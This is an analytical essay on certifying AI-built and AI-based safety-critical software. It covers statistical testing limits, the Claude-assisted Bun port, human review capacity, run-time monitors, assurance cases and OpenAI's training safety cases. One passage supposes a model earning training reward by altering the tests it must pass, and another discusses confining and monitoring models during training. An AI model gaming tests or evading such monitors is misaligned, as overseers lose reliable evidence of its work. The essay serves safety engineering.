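Even a requirement that a network tolerate slight changes to a picture can be badly specified. Suppose a distant aircraft, 12 pixels wide and 4 high, appears through haze as a patch five grey levels darker than the sky. A developer might try to prove that the network still detects it when each pixel changes by up to five levels. But that range includes a picture in which all 48 pixels match the sky, and the network should report nothing there. The same limit also excludes some changes that the network should tolerate. Moving a dark, clear aircraft one pixel to the left changes the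 pixels at its edges by far more than five levels, so the proof would not cover it. A proof about one picture also does not extend to the next picture, or to different scenes such as gliders over snow.

### How many hours a test needs

When proof is not feasible, a developer can run the system for a long time and count the failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is *e*^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

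| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Level C) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million (Level B) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion (Level A) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred rigs could complete the first row in about four months, but no realistic number could complete the last. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, also looked for ways around the problem. One was to run several separately written versions of a program and assume that they fail independently, but the paper found that confirming this assumption would take as much testing as it was meant to save. The same difficulty would affect two networks trained on similar images.

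Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence for a system is that it has run for *N* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *N* hours without failing is roughly even. They accept that other evidence, such as a good development process, can justify more confidence, but they doubt that it could justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

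A neural network has less of that other evidence than conventional software, so more of the argument depends on testing. It is feasible to test for the failure rate required at Level C, the highest level the draft ED-324 covers. But the developer would have to restart the count of test hours after each retraining, and someone has to know what was actually in the sky during all 300,000 hours.

Levy and Perl favour a statistical shortcut called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA uses the curve to estimate the chance of a score high enough to cause an error, even if no test produced one. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But an error of one percentage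 point would be far too large for a target of one in 100,000. Rare failures also lie at the far end of the curve, where there is least data to confirm its shape. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not hold for every kind of input.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require them for learned components. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so its failure probability is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs.

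Pai works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The hazard is minor, because the pilots are looking out too. After dividing up the tolerable risk, he allows the component to miss a sign in no more than two taxi operations in 10,000. The network sees 12 images before the aircraft gets too close to stop, and a simple program raises the alarm if it finds the sign in at least six. A warning therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is:

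```
P(no warning) = sum, for i = 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)
```

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. With *p* at 0.124, the result is almost exactly the permitted two in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses one image in ten can support a warning that fails about one time in 20,000.

This result is useful because it gives the people training the network a number that traces to the hazard assessment. But it assumes the misses are independent, and Pai says they aren't, since successive frames show the same sign in the same light. Suppose one sign in 100 is so dirty that the network misses it in every frame, and the network misses 9% of images of the other signs. Its average miss rate is still just under 0.1, but it fails to warn at one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

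Pai answers that the assumption is used only to set the requirements. Testers must then check all the requirements, including the limit on missed signs, using realistic sequences of images. This is a good answer, but it means a satisfactory score on single images is not enough. By the 3/*N* rule, testers would need about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a failure.

The method also provides a bound on generalisation, the kind of figure EASA asks for. A network that misses 10% of the test images may do worse on new ones. A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test images needed to limit the difference:

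```
number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

In this formula, ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two miss rates, and δ is the chance that the difference is larger than that. Pai takes ε as 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ as one in 1,000, which gives 26,393 images. The images must be independent, so 12 frames of one sign do not count as 12 independent images.

Because ε is squared, the number of images needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. Limiting the difference to one in 10,000 would take about 380 million images. The bound is conservative because it requires no assumptions about the pattern of errors, and Pai notes that other methods need fewer images if their assumptions hold. About 69,000 independent images with no misses would support a miss rate below one in 10,000 with the same 99.9% confidence.

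All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble operation. Suppose an aircraft detector will meet 2% of its traffic over snow, where it misses one aircraft in 50. Those misses alone amount to one in every 2,500 encounters. If the developer collected all the test data in summer, the detector could pass 30,000 encounters without a miss, and the 3/*N* rule would put its miss rate below one in 10,000. More summer tests could lower that figure further without revealing the misses over snow. Conditions may also drift after approval, as Pai points out, so a test set may stop being representative.

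## How much AI-built software people could review

Nearly every check in certification ends with a person reading something, and language models now write much faster than people read. It is therefore useful to estimate how many reviewers a developer would need to keep up.

### How fast people can review code

A common limit for careful review is about 200 lines of code an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, examined how review speed affects the share of defects removed. They used two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, in which developers log their time and mistakes and review their own work. After allowing for other possible explanations, they found support for the limit. Those developers already knew the code, so someone reading a model's code for the first time might well need longer.

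AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* allows a faster pace, up to 500 lines an hour, but advises giving a reviewer about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. It judges reviews by the number of defects found, so it doesn't show how many the reviewers missed.

### What a certified line costs

Reading the code is a small part of certifying it. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, cites "industry experience" figures from a report on aircraft radio software, written when DO-178B was the standard. The last column of the table converts these figures into time per line, assuming an eight-hour day.

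| Level | Lines per person per day | Time per line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 40–160 minutes |
| B | 8–20 | 24–60 minutes |
| C | 15–40 | 12–32 minutes |
| D | 25–64 | 8–19 minutes |

These figures presumably include requirements, reviews, tests and records, since typing 12 lines takes much less than a day. Reading the code once at 200 lines an hour takes 18 seconds per line, so the whole job at Level A takes roughly 130 to 530 times as long. Koopman says other cost models in the same report were less pessimistic, but the verification at Darlington, which took 35 person-years for about 26,000 lines, also falls within this range.

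Synopsys put the typical cost of DO-178 certification at $25 to $100 a line. It sold code-analysis tools, so it had a reason to make the work sound expensive, but Koopman's figures imply an even higher cost for Level A, between $83 and $333 a line if an engineer costs $1,000 a day.

### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that this took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. The Zig program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But he cites individual changes to the code, so others can check much of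 his account.

Reading 535,496 lines once, at 200 lines an hour, takes about 2,700 hours. Thirty people would have to read for eight hours every day to finish in the same 11 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hours | People needed for 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 lines, read once at 200 lines an hour | 2,700 | 30 |
| 500 lines an hour | 1,100 | 12 |
| Only four hours of reading a day | 2,700 | 61 |
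| Two independent readers | 5,400 | 61 |
| The Rust program as it stood in July, about 780,000 lines | 3,900 | 44 |
| Every line added in the merge, 1,009,272 | 5,000 | 57 |
| Full Level A work at 12 lines a day | 357,000 | 4,100 |
| Full Level A work at 3 lines a day | 1,428,000 | 16,200 |

Most of these changes roughly halve or double the answer. The definition of "reviewed" matters most by far. If the code needs everything that Level A requires, and not just a reader, the number of people rises more than a hundredfold, to between 200 and 810 working for a year. Those figures include writing the code, which the model would do, but Ansys estimates that verification can take up to 80% of such a budget, so removing the cost of writing would probably not reduce the total very much. At Synopsys's rates, certification would cost $13 million to $54 million, while Sumner puts the cost of running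 the model at about $165,000.

The 11-day deadline matters only if code keeps being written at the same pace. Three engineers could read the whole program once in a little over five months, which is reasonable compared with the year Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed to write it by hand. But if one engineer with a model produced that much code every 11 days, unread code would accumulate unless 30 people read full time.

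### What checked the port instead

Bun is not safety-critical, and its port was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun already had a large set of tests that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one version of Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests to make the port pass.

For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for bugs. The reviewing copies did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious mistakes, including code that released memory another component was still using. Sumner checked that the reviewing copies were finding real discrepancies. He also read a lot of the new code beside the old, but does not claim to have read all of it.

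By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner counted them before the first full release in Rust, so there may be more. One involved an assertion, a check that something is true, which in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent drops it from the version that users receive, so the released program never added the file. The two lines look almost identical, and a person reading them side by side could easily have approved the translation.

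Another fault came from a placeholder. The original code calculated the size of the blocks it reserved for file names, but the model set the size to 64 and added a comment saying the value was temporary. The change cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. If a requirement had stated the maximum, a tester could have checked the code against it.

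The port also copied an off-by-one indexing error from the Zig code. Agreement with the old program shows that a translation is accurate, but a certification project would still have to show that the old behaviour was right.

### Review under load

Few companies would hire 30 readers for every engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what one company did when its output rose. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes a developer proposes to the shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged.

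The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Some of that rise was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate of the gain linked to AI is about 1.46 times.

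Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people contributed, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

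These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so reviewers were not doing less work. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures are trends at a single company, which sells customer-support software and put no limit on AI spending, so they cannot show that AI alone caused the change.

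He and colleagues summarise other recent studies, which have mixed results. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the extra output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. In a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues (2026) found that code written with AI was no harder for developers to maintain later than code written without it.

A Level A project could not let a third of its changes through without human review unless it had qualified a tool to review them. But its reviewers could approve many changes without comment. A careful review that finds nothing wrong leaves much the same record as a glance, so an auditor might not notice from the paperwork that reviewers had stopped reading closely.

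### AI systems that AI helps to build

At AI companies, models now write much of the software used to build their successors. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a grade on Anthropic's own scale, and people still supervise work with that grade.

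Both figures come from the company, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Claude can also write a high share of the code without making a high share of the decisions, since a person may have specified and reviewed everything it wrote. The share of code that people reviewed would be more useful for traceability, but neither figure measures it.

How far anyone could trace such a system depends on whether they mean the training code, the data and environments, or the weights.

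Training code is ordinary software. An engineer can write the requirement "average the corrections from all the machines before changing the weights", link a function to it and test the function with small numbers. The cost per line would be similar to that of other software, and only the code behind the final model would need full tracing and testing, because most experiments never lead to a product. A bigger obstacle is that researchers often don't know what the code should do until they have tried it, so many of the requirements would be written after the code. Mistakes can also be hard to notice, because a faulty training program may run normally and produce a slightly worse model, and engineers don't know exactly how good the model should have been.

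An environment is a simulated task with a program that scores the model's attempts. Engineers can trace the scoring program to its requirements like any other code, but they may not be able to tell from the trace what the model will learn. Suppose an environment is meant to teach a model to fix bugs, and its code exactly matches the requirement to award a point when all the tests pass. If the model can also earn the point by altering the tests, training will encourage it to do so, and a reviewer has to think of that possibility in advance.

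The training data is too large for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 38,000 working years to read a trillion words. People can record where the data came from and which filters they applied, and they can read samples. By the 3/*N* rule, finding nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen documents would still allow for about a million harmful ones in a collection of a billion. When an earlier model wrote some of the data, people can record which model it was and what instructions it received, but no person chose each item for a reason that a reviewer could examine.

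A neural network's weights trace only to the training run that produced them, whether people or AI wrote the training code. When AI writes that code, auditors depend more on the records of the code and data, because they have little else besides tests of the finished model. If one model wrote the code, the environments and the tests, all three may share its mistakes.

### Small systems and cheaper evidence

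Engineers who certify software have a strong objection to the Bun calculation, because they deliberately keep critical programs small. A reactor's shutdown system would not contain half a million lines of code. AI can also draft requirements, traceability links and tests, so it should reduce the work of producing evidence as well as the work of writing code.

Suppose a critical program has 20,000 lines, and each line comes with five lines of requirements, tests and other records. If a model drafts all of it and people only read, reading everything once at 200 lines an hour takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. With two independent readers working at half that speed, the total is 2,400 hours, or less than a year and a half for one person. By Koopman's Level A figures, the same program would take between 7 and 30 person-years. On these assumptions, people could review a small AI-written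 system properly and still save a great deal of work.

This only works if reading a draft can adequately replace the work of writing it. A Level A line takes 40 minutes or more, and some of that time goes into typing and formatting, which a model can do. The rest includes decisions that engineers have to make when they write a requirement, as they did at Darlington, and a person who only reads a finished draft may miss them. Faster drafts also won't reduce the safety engineers' work, which will grow if the model adds more behaviour that needs their approval.

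The critical program also has to stay small even when code costs almost nothing to write. The model's work on Bun cost about 31 cents per line of the original, so a manufacturer might be tempted to add features that used to be too expensive. If the manufacturer keeps those features outside the critical program, it still has to show that they can't interfere with that program.

Finally, the developer has to spend some of its savings from AI on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while the number of reviewers grew far more slowly than the work they had to review. Certification rules could force a manufacturer to do better, provided the regulator checks how carefully people reviewed the evidence, not just whether they signed it.

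People could review the important part of the training code if developers can keep it short. They could not review a large model's weights in the same way, because nobody knows how to reduce the weights to a few thousand readable lines without losing what the model can do.

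## What can replace a complete trace

A developer who can't trace a component's behaviour to requirements needs some other reason to trust it. The four main proposals are to put the component under the control of a smaller one that people can trace, to argue explicitly that the whole system is safe, to make the component produce a proof that its output is correct, and to trace the written instructions that govern it.

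### Bounding the component

In run-time assurance, a simple, fully verified monitor overrides a complex component that leaves safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex component was a human pilot, whose behaviour nobody can trace to requirements either. The student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The monitor, Auto GCAS, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

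Engineers have for decades used a second system to keep a complex one within safe limits, often under the name Simplex. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. Under the 2021 revision, F3269-21, a safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. If something goes wrong, the monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function.

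Suppose a neural network steers a four-rotor delivery drone that must never come within five metres of a building, and the recovery function brakes it to a hover. Triggering that function at five metres would be too late, because a drone ten metres from a wall and flying towards it at 12 metres per second is obeying the limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states a rule allows from the smaller set of safe states, from which the system can keep obeying the rule.

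To find the safe states, the engineers need three figures. Half a second may pass before the brakes take effect, including the wait for the monitor's next check. During that time the network could still accelerate the drone by two metres per second every second, the most that the motors allow. The drone then slows by four metres per second every second. At a speed of *v*, the distance it needs is:

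```
stopping distance = 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)² / 8
```

The first two terms cover the half-second delay and the last covers braking. Adding the five-metre margin gives the distance at which the monitor has to take over.

| Speed towards the building | Stopping distance | Monitor takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5.4 m | 10.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 14.4 m | 19.4 m |
| 12 m/s | 27.4 m | 32.4 m |
| 16 m/s | 44.4 m | 49.4 m |

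The monitor needs only a few lines of code, which engineers can trace, review and test as they would the spoiler function. They can't save work by giving it a lower assurance level. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the group that revised the standard, explains that the monitor and recovery function need the level that the complex function would have needed. But the developer can retrain the network without revising the monitor's evidence, because the formula depends on the motors and brakes, not on the network's judgement.

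People still have to understand the drone's physics. If a tailwind cuts the braking to three metres per second every second, a drone that starts braking from 12 metres per second needs 34.4 metres to stop. The monitor takes over 32.4 metres from the building, so the drone hits it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when reality differs significantly from it. Engineers can design for the weaker braking, but then the monitor takes over at 39.4 metres on calm days too, and the drone makes slower progress between buildings.

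### Where a monitor cannot help

The drone's monitor works because a laser can measure the distance to a wall. If the drone must also avoid landing where a child is about to run, no instrument can measure that danger. Nobody can define it in terms of pixels either, just as nobody can define a glider that way. The developer could train a second network to recognise it, but then the monitor would be as hard to trace as the controller.

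*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) deals with part of this problem by applying the design to perception instead of control. It favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor over copies of one learned component. That could help a drone detect a solid obstacle, but it doesn't define "a child who is about to run".

A monitor also needs a safe fallback. A drone with rotors can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, and if it flies into a valley too narrow to turn in, there may be no command that saves it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if any speed, height or other operating condition lacks a monitor or a recovery function, the standard says the developer must provide one or prohibit the component from operating there.

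Developers may not have to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Roughly, the system lets the complex controller act only after checking a plan for getting to safety afterwards. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In simulated groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method allows a much wider choice of fallback, but the checks still need a definition of "safe" and a model that predicts where each command leads.

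A language model that advises doctors during emergencies has both problems. Nobody can write a formula that defines harmful advice, and withholding an answer may also harm the patient.

### Arguing the case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the drone, the top claim might be "the drone will not hit a building". The claims supporting it would be that the monitor's code is correct, that the laser detects every wall in time and that the brakes perform as assumed, each with its own evidence. The British inspectorate required such a case for Sizewell B.

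Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C leaves most of its argument unstated. The Overarching Properties are an attempt to state what any such argument must establish. *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a 2019 NASA report by Holloway, explains them. An applicant who shows that a product has all three properties should be able to get approval without following a fixed list of objectives. The faults in the spoiler example show what each property excludes.

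| Property | What the developer has to show | Fault in the spoiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written definition of the behaviour is correct and complete for what people want | HLR-1 doesn't specify one landing-gear leg or both |
| Correctness | The product does what the definition requires in foreseeable conditions | The programmer types 720 instead of 72 |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect | Line 7 keeps the spoilers down when the flaps are up |

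For conventional code, a trace supplies much of the evidence for correctness and innocuity. For a neural network, tests can support correctness, but innocuity is harder to show because there is no list of what else the network has learned to do. The drone's monitor supplies some of the missing evidence because, whatever else the network has learned, it can't fly the drone into a wall if the monitor's assumptions hold.

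The main objection to assurance cases is that a wrong argument can still convince people. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the people who prepared and checked it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

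We can't tell from one accident how often reviewers miss such flaws, but they work under difficult conditions. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of large cases often have to extract the argument from the text before they can judge it. They usually know the system less well than its developers do, and some comment mainly on the presentation.

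Yu and colleagues also asked four language models to review assurance cases from healthcare, automotive and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up and gave advice too general to use, so Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. All four models are now out of date. The study's scores for coherence, usefulness and informativeness don't show how many serious flaws a model misses, which is what a certifier would most want to know.

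Supporters of assurance cases reply that reviewers should look for reasons the argument might fail. Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used notation for drawing these arguments, has an extension for recording such challenges. Reviewers can record evidence against a claim, such as a test in which the drone hit a wall, or a weakness in the claim's support, such as the fact that all the brake tests took place in calm air. Recording an objection makes it harder to ignore, but someone still has to think of it, for example by noticing that no brake test included a tailwind.

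### Safety cases for AI training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of this for its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

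According to a Chinese news report, Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does. Several of the rules resemble practices in certification:

- A team member other than the author writes a dissent report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
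- Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run.
- The company keeps tamper-proof records of what the model did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.
- If somebody finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

The last rule is a simple but demanding form of change impact analysis, because work stops until somebody shows that the argument still holds. The dissent report is also a good idea, since it gives one person the job of disagreeing. But the dissenter and the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to continue, so they lack the independence that nuclear verifiers have. OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case, but the case does not need an outside regulator's approval.

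The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement-learning training but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and stronger requirements for evidence during training.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on OpenAI's decision to cancel a model's release, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that meeting every guideline would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks, since a capable model might do something not on it. He still thinks that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice. Both judgements seem right. The guidelines would make it harder to continue a run without thinking about its dangers, but they only describe how to assemble and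 challenge a safety argument, and nobody yet has the evidence to complete one for a very capable model.

### Proving the output

For some tasks, a developer can require an AI system to supply a mathematical proof, rather than an argument, that the program it writes has a stated property. A small, trusted checker then verifies each step mechanically, however hard the proof was to find. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, some step won't follow from the ones before it, and the checker will reject the proof. People have to trust the checker, but they don't need to understand the model's weights or how it found the proof.

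CompCert, the verified compiler, shows that people can produce and check proofs of this kind for useful software, and DO-333 already gives credit for sound proofs in aviation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a far more ambitious use. Its framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. Where certainty is impossible, the proof might instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

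For the drone, the world model would contain the half-second delay and the braking rate, and the specification would contain the five-metre limit. An AI could then write a new controller and prove that it never breaks the limit.

Even with a valid proof, the drone could hit a building, because the world model omits the tailwind. A proof can't establish that its description of the world is accurate or that its specification captures everything people care about, so proving the spoiler code correct would not have helped Lufthansa flight 2904.

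In Zietsman's example, one way to assure the neural networks in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system is to verify that they match the original table of advice for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors, limited manoeuvres and a cooperative pilot in the other aircraft. If that pilot does something unexpected, the assurance no longer applies, even if the networks match the table exactly.

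Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that a specification is much shorter than the system it governs, so people can focus their review on it. The world model can also allow for uncertainty, for example by using a range of braking rates. And a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a fallback when the predictions are wrong. These replies are persuasive for a drone or a reactor, where engineers already have good models. They are much weaker for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has a mathematical model of how advice changes what a person does, or a precise definition of which changes are harmful.

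### Tracing the instructions

Zietsman accepts that developers can't trace an AI system's behaviour as they trace conventional code, and proposes applying aviation's rules to the system's written instructions instead. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software, often works from a file that sets out its job and its limits. Because people write these files, they can also review them.

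Zietsman wants each document to link its rules to ways of checking them, specify what evidence is sufficient, and state when it stops being valid. Suppose a company lets an agent edit the spoiler software. "Review outputs before accepting them" wouldn't meet these requirements, because it doesn't specify what to look for or what to do about a problem. A better rule would be "The agent shall not change any requirement; an engineer compares the requirement files before and after each task and rejects the work if they differ". The document might also expire whenever the company changes the model or gives the agent a new tool. Under DO-330, an applicant has to show that an old tool qualification still applies, and Zietsman wants the same burden of proof here.

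The evidence so far is thin. Zietsman scored 34 such documents on seven principles, and 32 of them (94%) failed, scoring below 3.5 out of seven. The average was about 2.6. None of the documents stated when it would expire, which others can easily check. But Zietsman designed the scoring system himself, and the five raters were AI models from two families. The failure rate also depends heavily on the choice of principles. An earlier version with five principles failed only 37% of documents. The rate rose partly because the new version added the expiry rule, on which every document scored zero. Zietsman acknowledges that nobody has tested whether documents with higher scores lead to fewer failures.

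A complete document doesn't make a model obey it. Zietsman accepts this and claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people an auditable reason to review the document. Such a condition is worth including because it takes little effort and might expose cases where a company changes the model but keeps the old instructions. It applies only to the instructions, so the company still needs tests, logs and limits on access to check and restrict what the agent does.

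### Systems with no defined use

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a more basic objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Safety engineers derive hazards, requirements and tests from a system's intended use. A general-purpose model has no defined use, so this process can't begin. The same model may draft a birthday message, where a wrong number is harmless, and give instructions for repairing a gas boiler, where it could be fatal. The company that trained the model doesn't know which task its customers will give it.

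The objection also applies to most of the replacements for a trace. A monitor needs limits, which depend on what the system is doing, and a proof needs a specification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", so an argument about every possible context would fit this definition poorly.

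One reply is to assess each application separately, which is close to Khlaaf's own remedy of defining an operational design domain. A company that uses a language model to write spoiler code has a defined use, a hazard assessment and requirements, even though the model has many other uses. This works well when one organisation controls the application and is responsible for it, but it doesn't cover a public chatbot, whose users choose the applications.

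AI companies more often respond by defining the harm instead of the use. Requirements such as "the model shall not help anyone make a nerve agent" or "the model shall not leave its test environment" apply whatever the customer is doing, much as SYS-2, which forbids extending the spoilers in flight, applies to every flight. The developer can then argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, or that other safeguards would stop it. This is a reasonable way to deal with a few catastrophic outcomes, but it leaves out the gas boiler and thousands of other ordinary hazards that an engineer would find only by asking what the system is for.

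A third possibility is to argue that a specific, defined activity is safe. During a training run, the company chooses the tasks, the computers and the connections to the outside world, so it can write requirements for all of them. OpenAI's guidelines take this approach, so Khlaaf's objection is much weaker against them. The objection applies fully once the company releases the model and other people decide what to do with it.
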